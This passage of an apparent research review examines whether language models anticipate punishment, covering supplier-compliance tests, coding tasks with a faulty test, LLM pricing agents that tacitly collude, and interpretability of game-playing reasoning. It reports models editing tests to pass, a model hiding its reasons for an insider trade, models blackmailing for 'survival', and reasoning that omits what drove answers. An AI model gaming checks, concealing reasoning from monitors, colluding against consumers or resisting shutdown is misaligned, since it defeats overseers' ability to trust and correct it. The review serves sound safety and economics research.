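Qwen's choices were close to what the calculation recommends, although its perfect record under the commanding rule was not evidence of foresight. Because the policy supplied the reasoning, this result shows that Qwen could apply the comparison, but not that it would think of it unprompted. Gemini chose an uncertified supplier every time, even when this would probably have cost the company more. It may have followed the board's demand for low costs and ignored the condition attached to it. Whatever the reason, Gemini's earlier fall and recovery are weaker evidence of calculation than they first appeared.

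The models' explanations do not settle whether they weighed the fine. Okamoto and colleagues had a language model classify 6,743 answers that broke the rule, and 96% of them mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. The main category covered answers that raised the conflict but still recommended the uncertified supplier. It included both remarks that the company should technically use a certified supplier and claims that the company would come out ahead even after paying the fine. Only the claims involve weighing a sanction, and the published figures count them together with the remarks.

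This openness contrasts with an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, first posted in 2023. As Okamoto and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure from its managers, made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasons when reporting back.

### News of another office's fine

Compliance also rose sharply when the colleague who asked for the toner mentioned that another office had been fined $4,800 after an audit caught it using an uncertified supplier. With the neutral wording and the small fine, this message raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%.

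The models had learned of an actual punishment, so this is reactive adjustment and not clear evidence that they foresaw one. A model could still use the news to make a better forecast, because it shows that audits happen and that fines can be twice as large as the legal department's note suggested. With a $4,800 fine, obeying is cheaper if the chance of paying is above 50%. One audit at one office is weak evidence that the chance is that high, particularly when the prompt still describes detection as unlikely. The message also ended with a reminder from the legal department to keep the case in mind, which a model could take as an instruction.

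Grok's compliance also rose after news that involved no punishment. In another version, the other office had used a certified supplier and passed an audit, and the legal department was happy. Compliance rose from 8% to 60%. The increase could reflect a higher estimate of the risk, since the message revealed that audits happen, but it could also reflect imitation of the other office or deference to the legal department. In a third version, the other office had used an uncertified supplier, escaped an audit and saved about $2,400. With the medium fine, Grok's compliance then fell from 83% to 40%. This would be expected if the model lowered its estimate of the risk, but also if it copied the other office.

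A better test would report the same audit and fine, but add that the state had since ended all audits. A model that followed the rule because it expected to be caught otherwise should then go back to the cheap supplier.

### An auditor with no stated penalty

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models on a threat of detection alone. Seven models worked on 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five automated tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one program had to recognise palindromes, ignoring spaces and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

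One test was faulty, so no honest solution could pass them all. Ozer and Nti counted a model as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code that broke the specification to pass the faulty test. In half of the attempts, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every file change, but it did not mention a fine or any other consequence.

| Model | Cheated without the auditor note | Cheated with the auditor note |
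|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The note clearly reduced cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and made no clear difference in the other models. Ozer and Nti planned in advance to test its average effect across five of the models, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They added Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash later, so the comparisons between models are exploratory.

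With the auditor note, DeepSeek and Qwen thought about detection more often when they cheated, but neither cheated less. Ozer and Nti had two language models read the reasoning in every attempt that involved cheating. The share of these attempts in which the model considered whether someone would notice rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one attempt, Qwen edited the faulty test and predicted that a human auditor would approve, reasoning that the auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". A model that does this may be able to anticipate punishment but see no reason to expect any. Adding a stated penalty to the note would show whether such models still cheat when they cannot expect approval.

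How often a model mentions getting caught is also a poor guide to whether a threat deters it. In a separate part of the experiment, Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine having human impulses and choose between an honest option and a shortcut at work. DeepSeek gave fear of being caught or of damage to its standing as the main reason for 17 of its refusals to take the shortcut, and Qwen did so for 36. GPT-5.6 Sol gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and never cited such fears. Yet of the three, only GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the auditor on the programming tasks.

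A clearer rule had a much larger effect than the auditor. When the prompt omitted the auditor note but stated that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. As with the commanding rule for suppliers, this result shows that the models follow explicit instructions but leaves open whether they anticipate punishment.

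In both experiments, the authority is a fixed description. The regulator never audits anyone during the task, and the auditor never replies, so a model only has to judge a stated risk. Real regulators respond to what they observe, for example by inspecting past offenders more often or raising fines when violations spread. Companies that fix prices face such regulators, as well as competitors who can retaliate by cutting prices.

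## Price cuts avoided for fear of a price war

A company that undercuts a competitor gains customers until the competitor cuts its own price. If both companies expect that response, they may keep prices high without agreeing to. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the threatened punishment is a price war. When the threat works, no price war happens, so high prices alone cannot show that either company feared one.

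In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) looked for fear of a price war in the plans that pricing agents wrote, then tested whether the plans affected prices. They revised the paper in August 2026, but their main experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### What a price cut gains

In each run, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit costs a firm 1 dollar to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

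q₁ = 100 × A₁/(A₁ + A₂ + 1)

units, where A₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and A₂ = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25). A lower price takes customers from the competitor and attracts some who would otherwise have bought nothing. The agents never saw this formula and had to learn from their own sales. In two thirds of the runs, Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, and the figures here undo that scaling.

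| Firm's price | Competitor's price | Firm's profit per round | Competitor's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. If both firms charge the monopoly price, one of them can gain about 7.4 dollars in a single round by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the competitor then charges the competitive price for one round and the first firm does the same, the first firm loses about 11.5 dollars. So even a one-round price war makes the cut unprofitable, if the competitor starts one.

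### Two prompts and two files

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore pricing strategies. In the first, the profit prompt, they also told the agent not to do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, the volume prompt, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a firm usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars, or revealed that the competitor was a computer program.

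GPT-4 had no memory of earlier rounds, so in each round the agent wrote one file of plans and one of insights, which it received back in the next round. It also saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds.

Across 21 runs with each prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 with the volume prompt, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. They were considerably higher with the profit prompt and exceeded the monopoly price in some runs. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain prices above the monopoly price, because two firms charging more than 1.93 would both gain if one cut its price slightly and the other matched it.

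The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues used a language model to convert each of the 239 into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared it with reference sentences about avoiding or starting a price war. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding one. The profit prompt produced 60% of those 221 sentences but slightly less than half of all the text.

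### Implanting a plan

The prompt that led to higher prices also led to more talk of avoiding price wars, but this correlation does not show that the talk affected the prices. To test whether it did, Fish and colleagues changed the text and observed what happened to the price, a method they call implantation.

The researchers chose three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans written under the profit prompt. One was an instruction to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They then returned a completed run to the start of an early round, with the same market history, and replaced one agent's whole plan with one of these sentences. They also emptied its insights file, in case the old insights contradicted the new plan. They had the agent set its price for that round again and compared the new price with the original.

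They repeated this with each of the three sentences, for both agents, in rounds 2 through 13 of all 42 runs, for a total of 3,024 resets. They later implanted four sentences about undercutting the competitor in the same way, for another 4,032 resets.

| Implanted plan | Change in price, profit prompt | Change in price, volume prompt | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
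| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The average increase of 0.039 is slightly more than 4% of the monopoly markup over cost, which the paper rounds to 5%, and about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect is small, but it is causal evidence, which most experiments with written reasoning lack.

The price-war sentences had a smaller effect on agents with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention them. A simpler possibility is that the profit prompt had already raised prices in these early rounds, which would have left them less room to rise and more room to fall, matching the pattern in the table.

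### Fear or obedience

Emptying the insights file could itself have changed prices, but it cannot explain the whole result, because the agents lost their insights in both sets of resets and prices moved in opposite directions. The difference of 0.077 between the two sets must come from the implanted plans, but how much each plan contributed is uncertain. For example, if losing the old files raised prices by 0.02 on its own, the price-war sentences would have added only 0.019. Implanting a neutral sentence would show how much prices change without either plan.

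A harder problem is that all three price-war sentences are instructions to avoid drastic price drops or constant undercutting, with the risk of a price war given as the reason. An agent could follow them without considering the reason. The comparison with undercutting plans does not resolve this, because those plans also contain instructions that the agents followed.

Two experiments could test whether the agent fears a price war or is just following advice. One would keep the advice but change the reason, for instance by telling the agent to avoid drastic price drops because customers associate high prices with quality. If prices rose just as much, the threat of a price war would not explain the increase. The other would implant only a forecast, such as "the competitor will match any price cut" or "the competitor will not react to our prices". Neither forecast tells the agent what to charge,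 but an agent that weighs retaliation should set a higher price after the first than after the second.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how often such fears arise without being implanted. The 42 runs produced 25,200 plans, and fewer than 1% of them mentioned a price war. Implanting a sentence can show the effect of a concern once it is in the plan, but the agents may have kept prices high for other reasons when their plans did not mention one. The resets covered only rounds two to thirteen, whereas Fish and colleagues measured the high prices at the end of the runs.

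Fear of a price war could have raised prices even if the model had not correctly predicted its competitor's response or worked out that a cut would be unprofitable. The implanted sentences contain no estimate of how far the competitor would cut its prices, for how long, or what this would cost. Warnings about price wars are also common in business writing, so GPT-4 could have repeated one without examining its own market.

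### How competitors responded to lower prices

Fish and colleagues tested whether agents retaliated by measuring how each agent's price in rounds 101 to 300 depended on both firms' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, when the competitor's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower (a coefficient of 0.103). About half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the following round. With the volume prompt, the coefficient for the competitor's price was only 0.022, and chance could more easily explain it.

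The paper interprets these figures as a pattern of rewards and punishments that was steeper where agents wrote more about price wars. But a response of this size would be too small to deter a price cut. If a firm cut its price from 1.93 to 1.66 for one round and then returned to 1.93, these estimates imply that the competitor's price would fall by less than 3 cents and then recover. The first firm would lose about 2.6 dollars over the following rounds, much less than the 7.4 dollars it gained from the cut. If GPT-4 expected a damaging price war, the average response of its own copies did not justify it.

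Small responses to a competitor's price are not necessarily punishments. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a firm interested only in current profit also lowers its price when its competitor does, because the most profitable price has fallen. In this market, it would lower its price by roughly 36 to 44 cents for each dollar its competitor cut. When they told the open model gpt-oss-20b to maximise only current profit, the same kind of regression gave a coefficient of 0.21, twice GPT-4's, although a model following that instruction has no reason to punish.

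*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also did not find the link between the prompt and retaliation. The profit prompt again produced higher prices and more talk of avoiding price wars, but DeepSeek responded more strongly to the competitor's last price with the volume prompt (0.165) than with the profit prompt (0.077). DeepSeek's plans mentioned price wars 1,610 times, nearly seven times as often as GPT-4's in the same number of runs. But its prices were lower than GPT-4's, and with the volume prompt they averaged less than the competitive price.

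Tran and Yu tested retaliation more directly by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. They compared the competitor's next price in the copy with its price in the original. The table gives results for agents that used Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and files.

| Model and goal | Competitor's cut per dollar of the forced cut | Cut that would maximise current profit | Responses mentioning a price war or retaliation |
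|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, long-run profit | $1.01 | $0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2, current profit only | $0.45 | $0.40 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, long-run profit | $0.23 | $0.41 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, long-run profit | $0.42 | $0.40 | 5% |

When its goal was long-run profit, GPT-5.2 fully matched its competitor's price cuts. In one market with high prices, Tran and Yu changed the goal to current profit but kept the price history and the model's written plans, which included a rule to match price cuts. GPT-5.2 then lowered its price by only 40 cents for each dollar the competitor cut. Its retaliation therefore depended on whether future profits counted, and was not just a habit of copying the competitor or following its written plans.

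These tests show that GPT-5.2 would punish a price cut, but they don't show that it feared being punished for one. It reached stable prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, with clearly higher profits, in only two of eight runs. In another run, both firms stayed well above the monopoly price and earned less than they would have by competing.

### Which results extend to GPT-5.2

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated one part of their study with GPT-5.2. They ran 21 markets in which both agents used the profit prompt and the "high" reasoning setting. Prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.79, and profits averaged 27.2 dollars per firm, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

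Fish and colleagues did not report a GPT-5.2 version of the volume prompt, the count of price-war sentences, the implantation experiment or the regression. The GPT-5.2 results therefore confirm only that a newer model can arrive at high prices without being told to collude. The evidence that price-war plans cause higher prices still comes from the GPT-4 resets they ran in September and October 2024.

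High prices can also persist after the threat of punishment has gone. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns, to train the very small Qwen3-0.6B against a competitor that copied its last price. The model learned to stay near the monopoly price. It still charged a high price when paired with a copy of itself, even though neither copy reacted to a 10% cut and cutting would have been profitable. The model had learned from past punishment to avoid price cuts, and it kept avoiding them when they would no longer be punished.

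### When future profits matter less

A firm that cares less about the future has less reason to fear a price war. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding to the volume prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Over 12 runs, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, even though the threat should have mattered less to them.

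This result is fairly weak evidence against careful calculation. The prompt did not specify how much less later profits were worth. A cut from the monopoly price that triggers permanent competition is worthwhile only if each round's profit is worth less than about 39% of the previous round's. A model could reasonably interpret the instruction as a much milder preference for early profits.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told agents in a similar market exactly how much to value future profits. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were told to value each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, they settled at an average price of 1.80. When told that future profits were worth nothing, they settled at 1.47, the competitive price. A firm that anticipated retaliation would price the same way, but a model could also treat "patient"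 and "impatient" as cues to cooperate and compete.

GPT-5-mini's prices in the same experiment support the second explanation. Patient pairs charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. At that price, each firm earns about 24 dollars, only slightly more than the 22.3 it would earn by competing. Impatient pairs charged 1.05, just above cost, and earned about 2 dollars each. Either firm could have raised its price to about 1.33 and immediately earned around 8. The model moved its prices in the right direction but so far that it cannot have been maximising profit in either condition.

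Keppo and colleagues also hid one firm's prices from its competitor, which removes the risk that the competitor will retaliate against a price cut. The two DeepSeek agents' average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the agent with hidden prices first tried a higher price of 1.65. It moved to 1.55 in round 41, after its competitor had stayed at 1.60, and explained that the competitor's steady price let it capture more customers. The agent seems to have learned from watching its competitor that it could undercut safely, rather than working this out from what the competitor could see.

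### A warning and a hidden penalty

Firms that keep prices high may also fear a regulator. Garra tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1 in two conditions, with seven runs for each prompt. In one, the prompt warned that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might trigger penalties, but no penalty followed. In the other, a program reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed high, but nobody told the agents.

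The hidden penalty depended on the probability of detection and on accumulated damages. The probability was zero for the first 24 rounds. It then started at 2% and rose with the average price over the last 25 rounds, once that average was more than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A recent price increase raised the probability further.

In each round, the program calculated a firm's overcharge by multiplying its markup over the competitive price by the number of units it sold. It reduced the firm's earlier damages by 10% and added 15% of the new overcharge. It then multiplied the total by the probability of detection and subtracted the result from the firm's profit, so each firm lost the expected sanction instead of facing a random fine.

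Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price for a long time. Each overcharges its customers by about 16.5 dollars a round, and its damages level off at about 24.8. The probability of detection is 66%, so the penalty is about 16.3 dollars a round. This reduces the firm's profit from 33.8 to 17.4, which is less than it would earn at the competitive price.

| Condition | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, volume prompt |
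|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning, no penalty | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Hidden penalty, no warning | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Agents in the warning condition never paid a penalty, so the lower prices with the profit prompt cannot be a reaction to one. The agents may have anticipated punishment, or they may have treated the warning as an instruction. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion cut the average price of patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, a much larger fall than Garra found with a warning of penalties.

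With the hidden penalty, the agents could adjust only after their profits had fallen. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty", "fine" and "regulat" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. When they mentioned penalties, they usually meant sales lost by charging more than the competitor. To the agents, the deduction just made high prices less profitable, so the fall from 1.73 to 1.51 was a reaction to lower profits. It was larger than the fall after the warning.

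Neither price fall is certain. With the volume prompt, prices were already below the competitive level and rose slightly in both conditions. The statistical tests Garra reports for these prices compare the two prompts within each condition, not each condition with the market without a regulator.

Garra also concludes that both interventions made agents write less about price wars, because the number of sentences mentioning them fell from 1,610 without a regulator to 503 with the warning and 670 with the hidden penalty. However, the first figure appears to come from 42 runs and the others from 14 each. If so, agents wrote about 38 such sentences per run without a regulator, 36 with the warning and 48 with the hidden penalty. Agents under the hidden penalty would then have written more about price wars than agents without a regulator, even though they charged less.

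The experiment never combined the warning with the penalty, so it cannot show how agents respond to a threat that is both announced and real. A direct test would be to explain the penalty formula to the agents at the start and measure their prices in the first 24 rounds, before any deduction is possible. Those prices count towards the first average the regulator checks, so agents that anticipate the penalty should lower prices during these rounds, while agents that only react to penalties should keep prices high until their profits fall.

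## Punishment concepts inside a model while it plays

Much of the evidence that models anticipate punishment comes from what they write before they act. Fish and colleagues tested such text by implanting plans and observing how the price changed, but most experiments do not test the written reasons. Researchers can also search a model's internal activity while it reasons for concepts that it does not write down.

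### Reasons that the text leaves out

A model's chain of thought can misrepresent what produced its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 leading models on 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered that an Indian river was not south of an Argentine salt flat because the two lie in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. The order of the places seems to have affected the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned it. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking in 0.04%.

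Reasoning models are less reliable when a prompt contains a hint. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, told DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint had influenced the reasoning throughout.

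Conversely, a model can state a reason that has little effect on its decision. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models that chose to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Some of the models' reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such sentences and having the models write the rest again hardly changed the decision. A sentence about avoiding punishment might also have little effect on a decision to cooperate.

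In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 newer open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers, depending on the model.

### One model against five fixed opponents

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines the internal representations of the same 14-billion-parameter model while it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose between the two moves with equal probability. The other two played tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so only they could punish a defection.

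The prompt used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and labeled the moves Cooperate and Defect, but did not name the game or describe the opponent. It showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round. It also instructed the model to think step by step about what its opponent was likely to do and which action best served its long-run interest.

The stated probability did not match the actual length of the games. With a 70% chance of continuing, only about one game in 31,000 would reach round 30. A player who noticed this should have expected more rounds than the prompt implied, which would have strengthened the case for cooperating with an opponent that retaliates.

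### Interrupting the reasoning and deleting sentences

Tirapongprasert and colleagues first tracked how the model's choice developed. After each sentence of its reasoning, they cut off the text and used two multiple-choice questions to ask which of the five opponents it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option.

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move. The belief reached its final value a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against the constant defector, 82% against grim trigger, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice settled at a median of 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in belief.

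The late choice suggests that the written reasoning affected the move. By contrast, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B often settled on answers to easy questions long before their text revealed them. But interrupting a model shows only what it would answer at that point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that a decisive sentence may come late and still be almost certain to appear. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision to use a software tool from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The game-playing model could therefore have been likely to defect well before it would have answered "defect" if interrupted.

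Tirapongprasert and colleagues next deleted one sentence at a time from the finished reasoning, kept the rest unchanged, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions of the words in each later sentence. A large change meant the later sentence depended on the deleted one. These dependencies showed that the model typically reviewed the history, formed and checked a hypothesis about the opponent, and then calculated payoffs.

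Deleting a sentence can fail to show that its idea matters, because later sentences may repeat it. Macar and colleagues found that models often bring back a deleted idea when they write the rest again, and that plans are particularly hard to remove. The published deletion results also concern broad types of reasoning step, so they do not show whether sentences about punishment affected the model's moves.

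### How the Jacobian lens works

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for concepts missing from the text. The lens uses a model's internal state to estimate which words the model is poised to produce, whether or not it writes them. *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the 14-billion-parameter model computes a list of 5,120 numbers and updates it in 48 successive layers. After the last layer, it converts the list into a score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The lists in the middle layers are not yet in a form that this step can convert into meaningful scores.

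The lens translates them. For each layer ℓ, researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final list for the same token or a later one. Each entry of J_ℓ measures how much a small change in one number at layer ℓ changes one number in the final list, averaged over many texts and positions. Multiplying a middle-layer list by J_ℓ gives an estimate of its effect on the final list. The model's own last step then converts this estimate into a ranking of tokens.

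Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online introduction to the method, gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model can answer "eight" without writing "spider", but it needs the idea of a spider to reach that answer, and the lens is meant to reveal such intermediate steps.

The lens's readings are approximate. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens amounts to an average forecast of the model's coming output, and that the next few tokens and a small number of positions dominate this average. The lens replaces a complicated calculation with a linear one, and in Qwen3-8B the resulting error was largest in the early layers.

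The lens also reads single tokens, so it can pick up "black" without revealing whether the model is representing a black hole or black coffee (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*). Similarly, "punish" could belong to "they will punish me", "they punished me" or "I should punish them". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the lens useful but limited, and suggests using it to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

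### Punishment words that never reached the text

Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided the reasoning in each round into 40 equal segments and recorded the lens's top 20 candidates at every token. They searched these lists for groups of related words. The punishment group had nine words: "punish", "retaliate", six other forms of these two, and "vengeance".

In 70.6% of rounds, at least one word about punishment appeared in the lens but none appeared in the written reasoning. The figure was 73.9% for words about exploitation and 2.4% for words about reciprocity, which the model often wrote down.

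The 70.6% figure does not show that the model was concealing thoughts of punishment, because a model that writes "if I defect, they will defect from then on" has described a punishment without using any of the nine words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning hints, and that searching for particular words can mislead.

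The test for whether a word surfaced was also easy to pass, because a single match in a segment was enough. In one round that Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined closely, 605 tokens seem to have made up only about 3% of the reasoning, so a segment of that round would contain roughly 500 tokens and 10,000 lens candidates. Applying the same word list to the model's reasoning about an unrelated subject would show how often punishment words surface anyway.

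The differences between opponents are more informative, because the same test applied to all five.

| Opponent | Can it punish? | Segments with punishment words | Rounds in which the model identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | No | 55.8% | 96.0% |
| Always cooperates | No | 59.4% | 87.8% |
| Grim trigger | Yes | 68.4% | 20.7% |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 70.4% | 51.4% |
| Random | No | 74.2% | 26.1% |

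The random player produced the highest rate of punishment words, although its moves never depended on what the model did. If the words tracked real threats, its rate should have been close to those of the other two opponents that could not punish. Without the random player, the table would support the conclusion that the words tracked threats, because they surfaced about 10 percentage points more often against opponents that could retaliate, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

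Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that the opponent's unpredictable behaviour provoked thoughts of punishment. A random player defects after half of the model's defections, which can look like retaliation, and the model rarely recognised that its opponent was random. If so, the words reflected a mistaken belief about a threat. They may also reflect uncertainty, since they appeared more often against the three opponents that the model could not easily identify than against the two that it could.

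The existing data could help separate these explanations. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded the model's belief about its opponent in every round, so they could compare rounds in which it mistook the random player for a retaliator with rounds in which it identified that player correctly. If the words represent an expected punishment, they should appear more often when the model believes it faces a retaliator.

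Pattern-matching could also produce punishment words in every game. Textbooks call the 1-point payoff for mutual defection the "punishment" and the 0-point payoff for cooperating with a defector the "sucker's payoff". Both "punishment" and "sucker" are on the word lists, so they could appear because the model associates them with the game.

The labels Cooperate and Defect can trigger internal activity of this kind. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used an older and simpler lens on Llama-3-8B. In late layers, the probability of cooperation rose to about 95% and then fell, whether or not the prompt named the game and regardless of the scale of the payoffs. The late rise disappeared when they replaced the labels with Circle and Square.

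The word list was also entirely in English, although the 14-billion-parameter model is based on Qwen and the lens sometimes returned Chinese words, including one for "retaliate". *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 15 English and 35 Chinese terms to look for the idea of falsehood in another Qwen model. Adding Chinese words to the list might change the differences between opponents as well as the overall rate.

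### Past and future punishment

The word groups do not distinguish punishment the model expects from punishment it has already suffered. In the closely examined round, the 17th of a game against tit-for-tat, the model first considered that its opponent might be following tit-for-tat. It then wrote that the opponent was "trying to punish me" and trying to exploit its behaviour. The punishment it described was already under way, and thinking about it did not stop the model from defecting.

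The constant cooperator never defected, so punishment words in games against it could not reflect past punishment. They still appeared in 59.4% of segments, where they could represent a forecast, a textbook association or a plan to punish the opponent. They rarely prevented defection, since the model's probability of defecting after it had finished reasoning averaged 0.83 in these games.

Rounds before the opponent had defected would provide a cleaner test. In the first round of all 250 games, the model saw the same prompt and had no history to react to. Against grim trigger, punishment words that appear before the model's first defection also cannot be about an earlier punishment in that game. If punishment words were more common in those early rounds when the model went on to cooperate than when it defected, they might represent a threat that restrained it.

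### Defecting too early against grim trigger

The model's behaviour gives little sign that the threat of grim trigger restrained it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues counted a move as optimal if it was the best choice against the actual opponent in the current situation. By this measure, the model seems to play very well against grim trigger, since its probability of choosing the optimal move rose from 0.407 before reasoning to 0.879 afterwards.

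But the best move against grim trigger changes after the first defection. Until then, a player should cooperate, since a 70% chance of another round is well above the threshold of one half. Afterwards, the player should defect. The model's average probability of defecting was already 0.63 in rounds 1 to 10 and rose to 0.93 by the end.

An average of 0.63 over ten rounds implies about 6.3 defections. The model therefore first defected in about the fifth round on average, or earlier if it sometimes went back to cooperating. In roughly 25 of the 30 rounds, permanent punishment had already begun and defecting was the correct choice. A model that had never foreseen the punishment could score just as well in those rounds.

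The early defections do not prove that the model overlooked the threat either. It could not yet tell grim trigger from a constant cooperator, so it could have foreseen possible retaliation and decided to take the risk. Defecting for the rest of the game gains an expected 6.67 points against a constant cooperator and loses 2.67 against grim trigger, so a player should defect if it thinks the chance of facing the constant cooperator is above 29%.

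### What tit-for-tat makes worthwhile

Reasoning appeared to make the model play worse only against tit-for-tat. The probability of cooperating, the optimal move, fell from 0.713 before reasoning to 0.352 afterwards. The figures for the other opponents show that the model had no special insight into tit-for-tat before reasoning.

| Opponent | Best reply | Probability of defecting before reasoning | Probability of defecting after reasoning |
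|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | Defect | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | Defect | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation against all four opponents. Reasoning made it more likely to defect against each of them, which raised its score against three and lowered it against tit-for-tat. The increase in defection was smaller against tit-for-tat, which shows that the model distinguished it from the other opponents to some extent.

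The cost of defecting against tit-for-tat depends on what the player does next. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 points in the first round, 0 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on. With a 70% chance of another round, the expected total is

5 + 5(0.7)² + 5(0.7)⁴ + … = 5/(1 − 0.49) = 9.80

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Points in the first four rounds | Expected total |
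|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10.00 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 9.80 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 7.33 |

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns only slightly more than alternating between cooperation and defection, but clearly more than constant defection. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation lowers the total even less than alternating does, to an expected 9.90. The scoring treats every defection against tit-for-tat as equally wrong, although an occasional one barely lowers the total.

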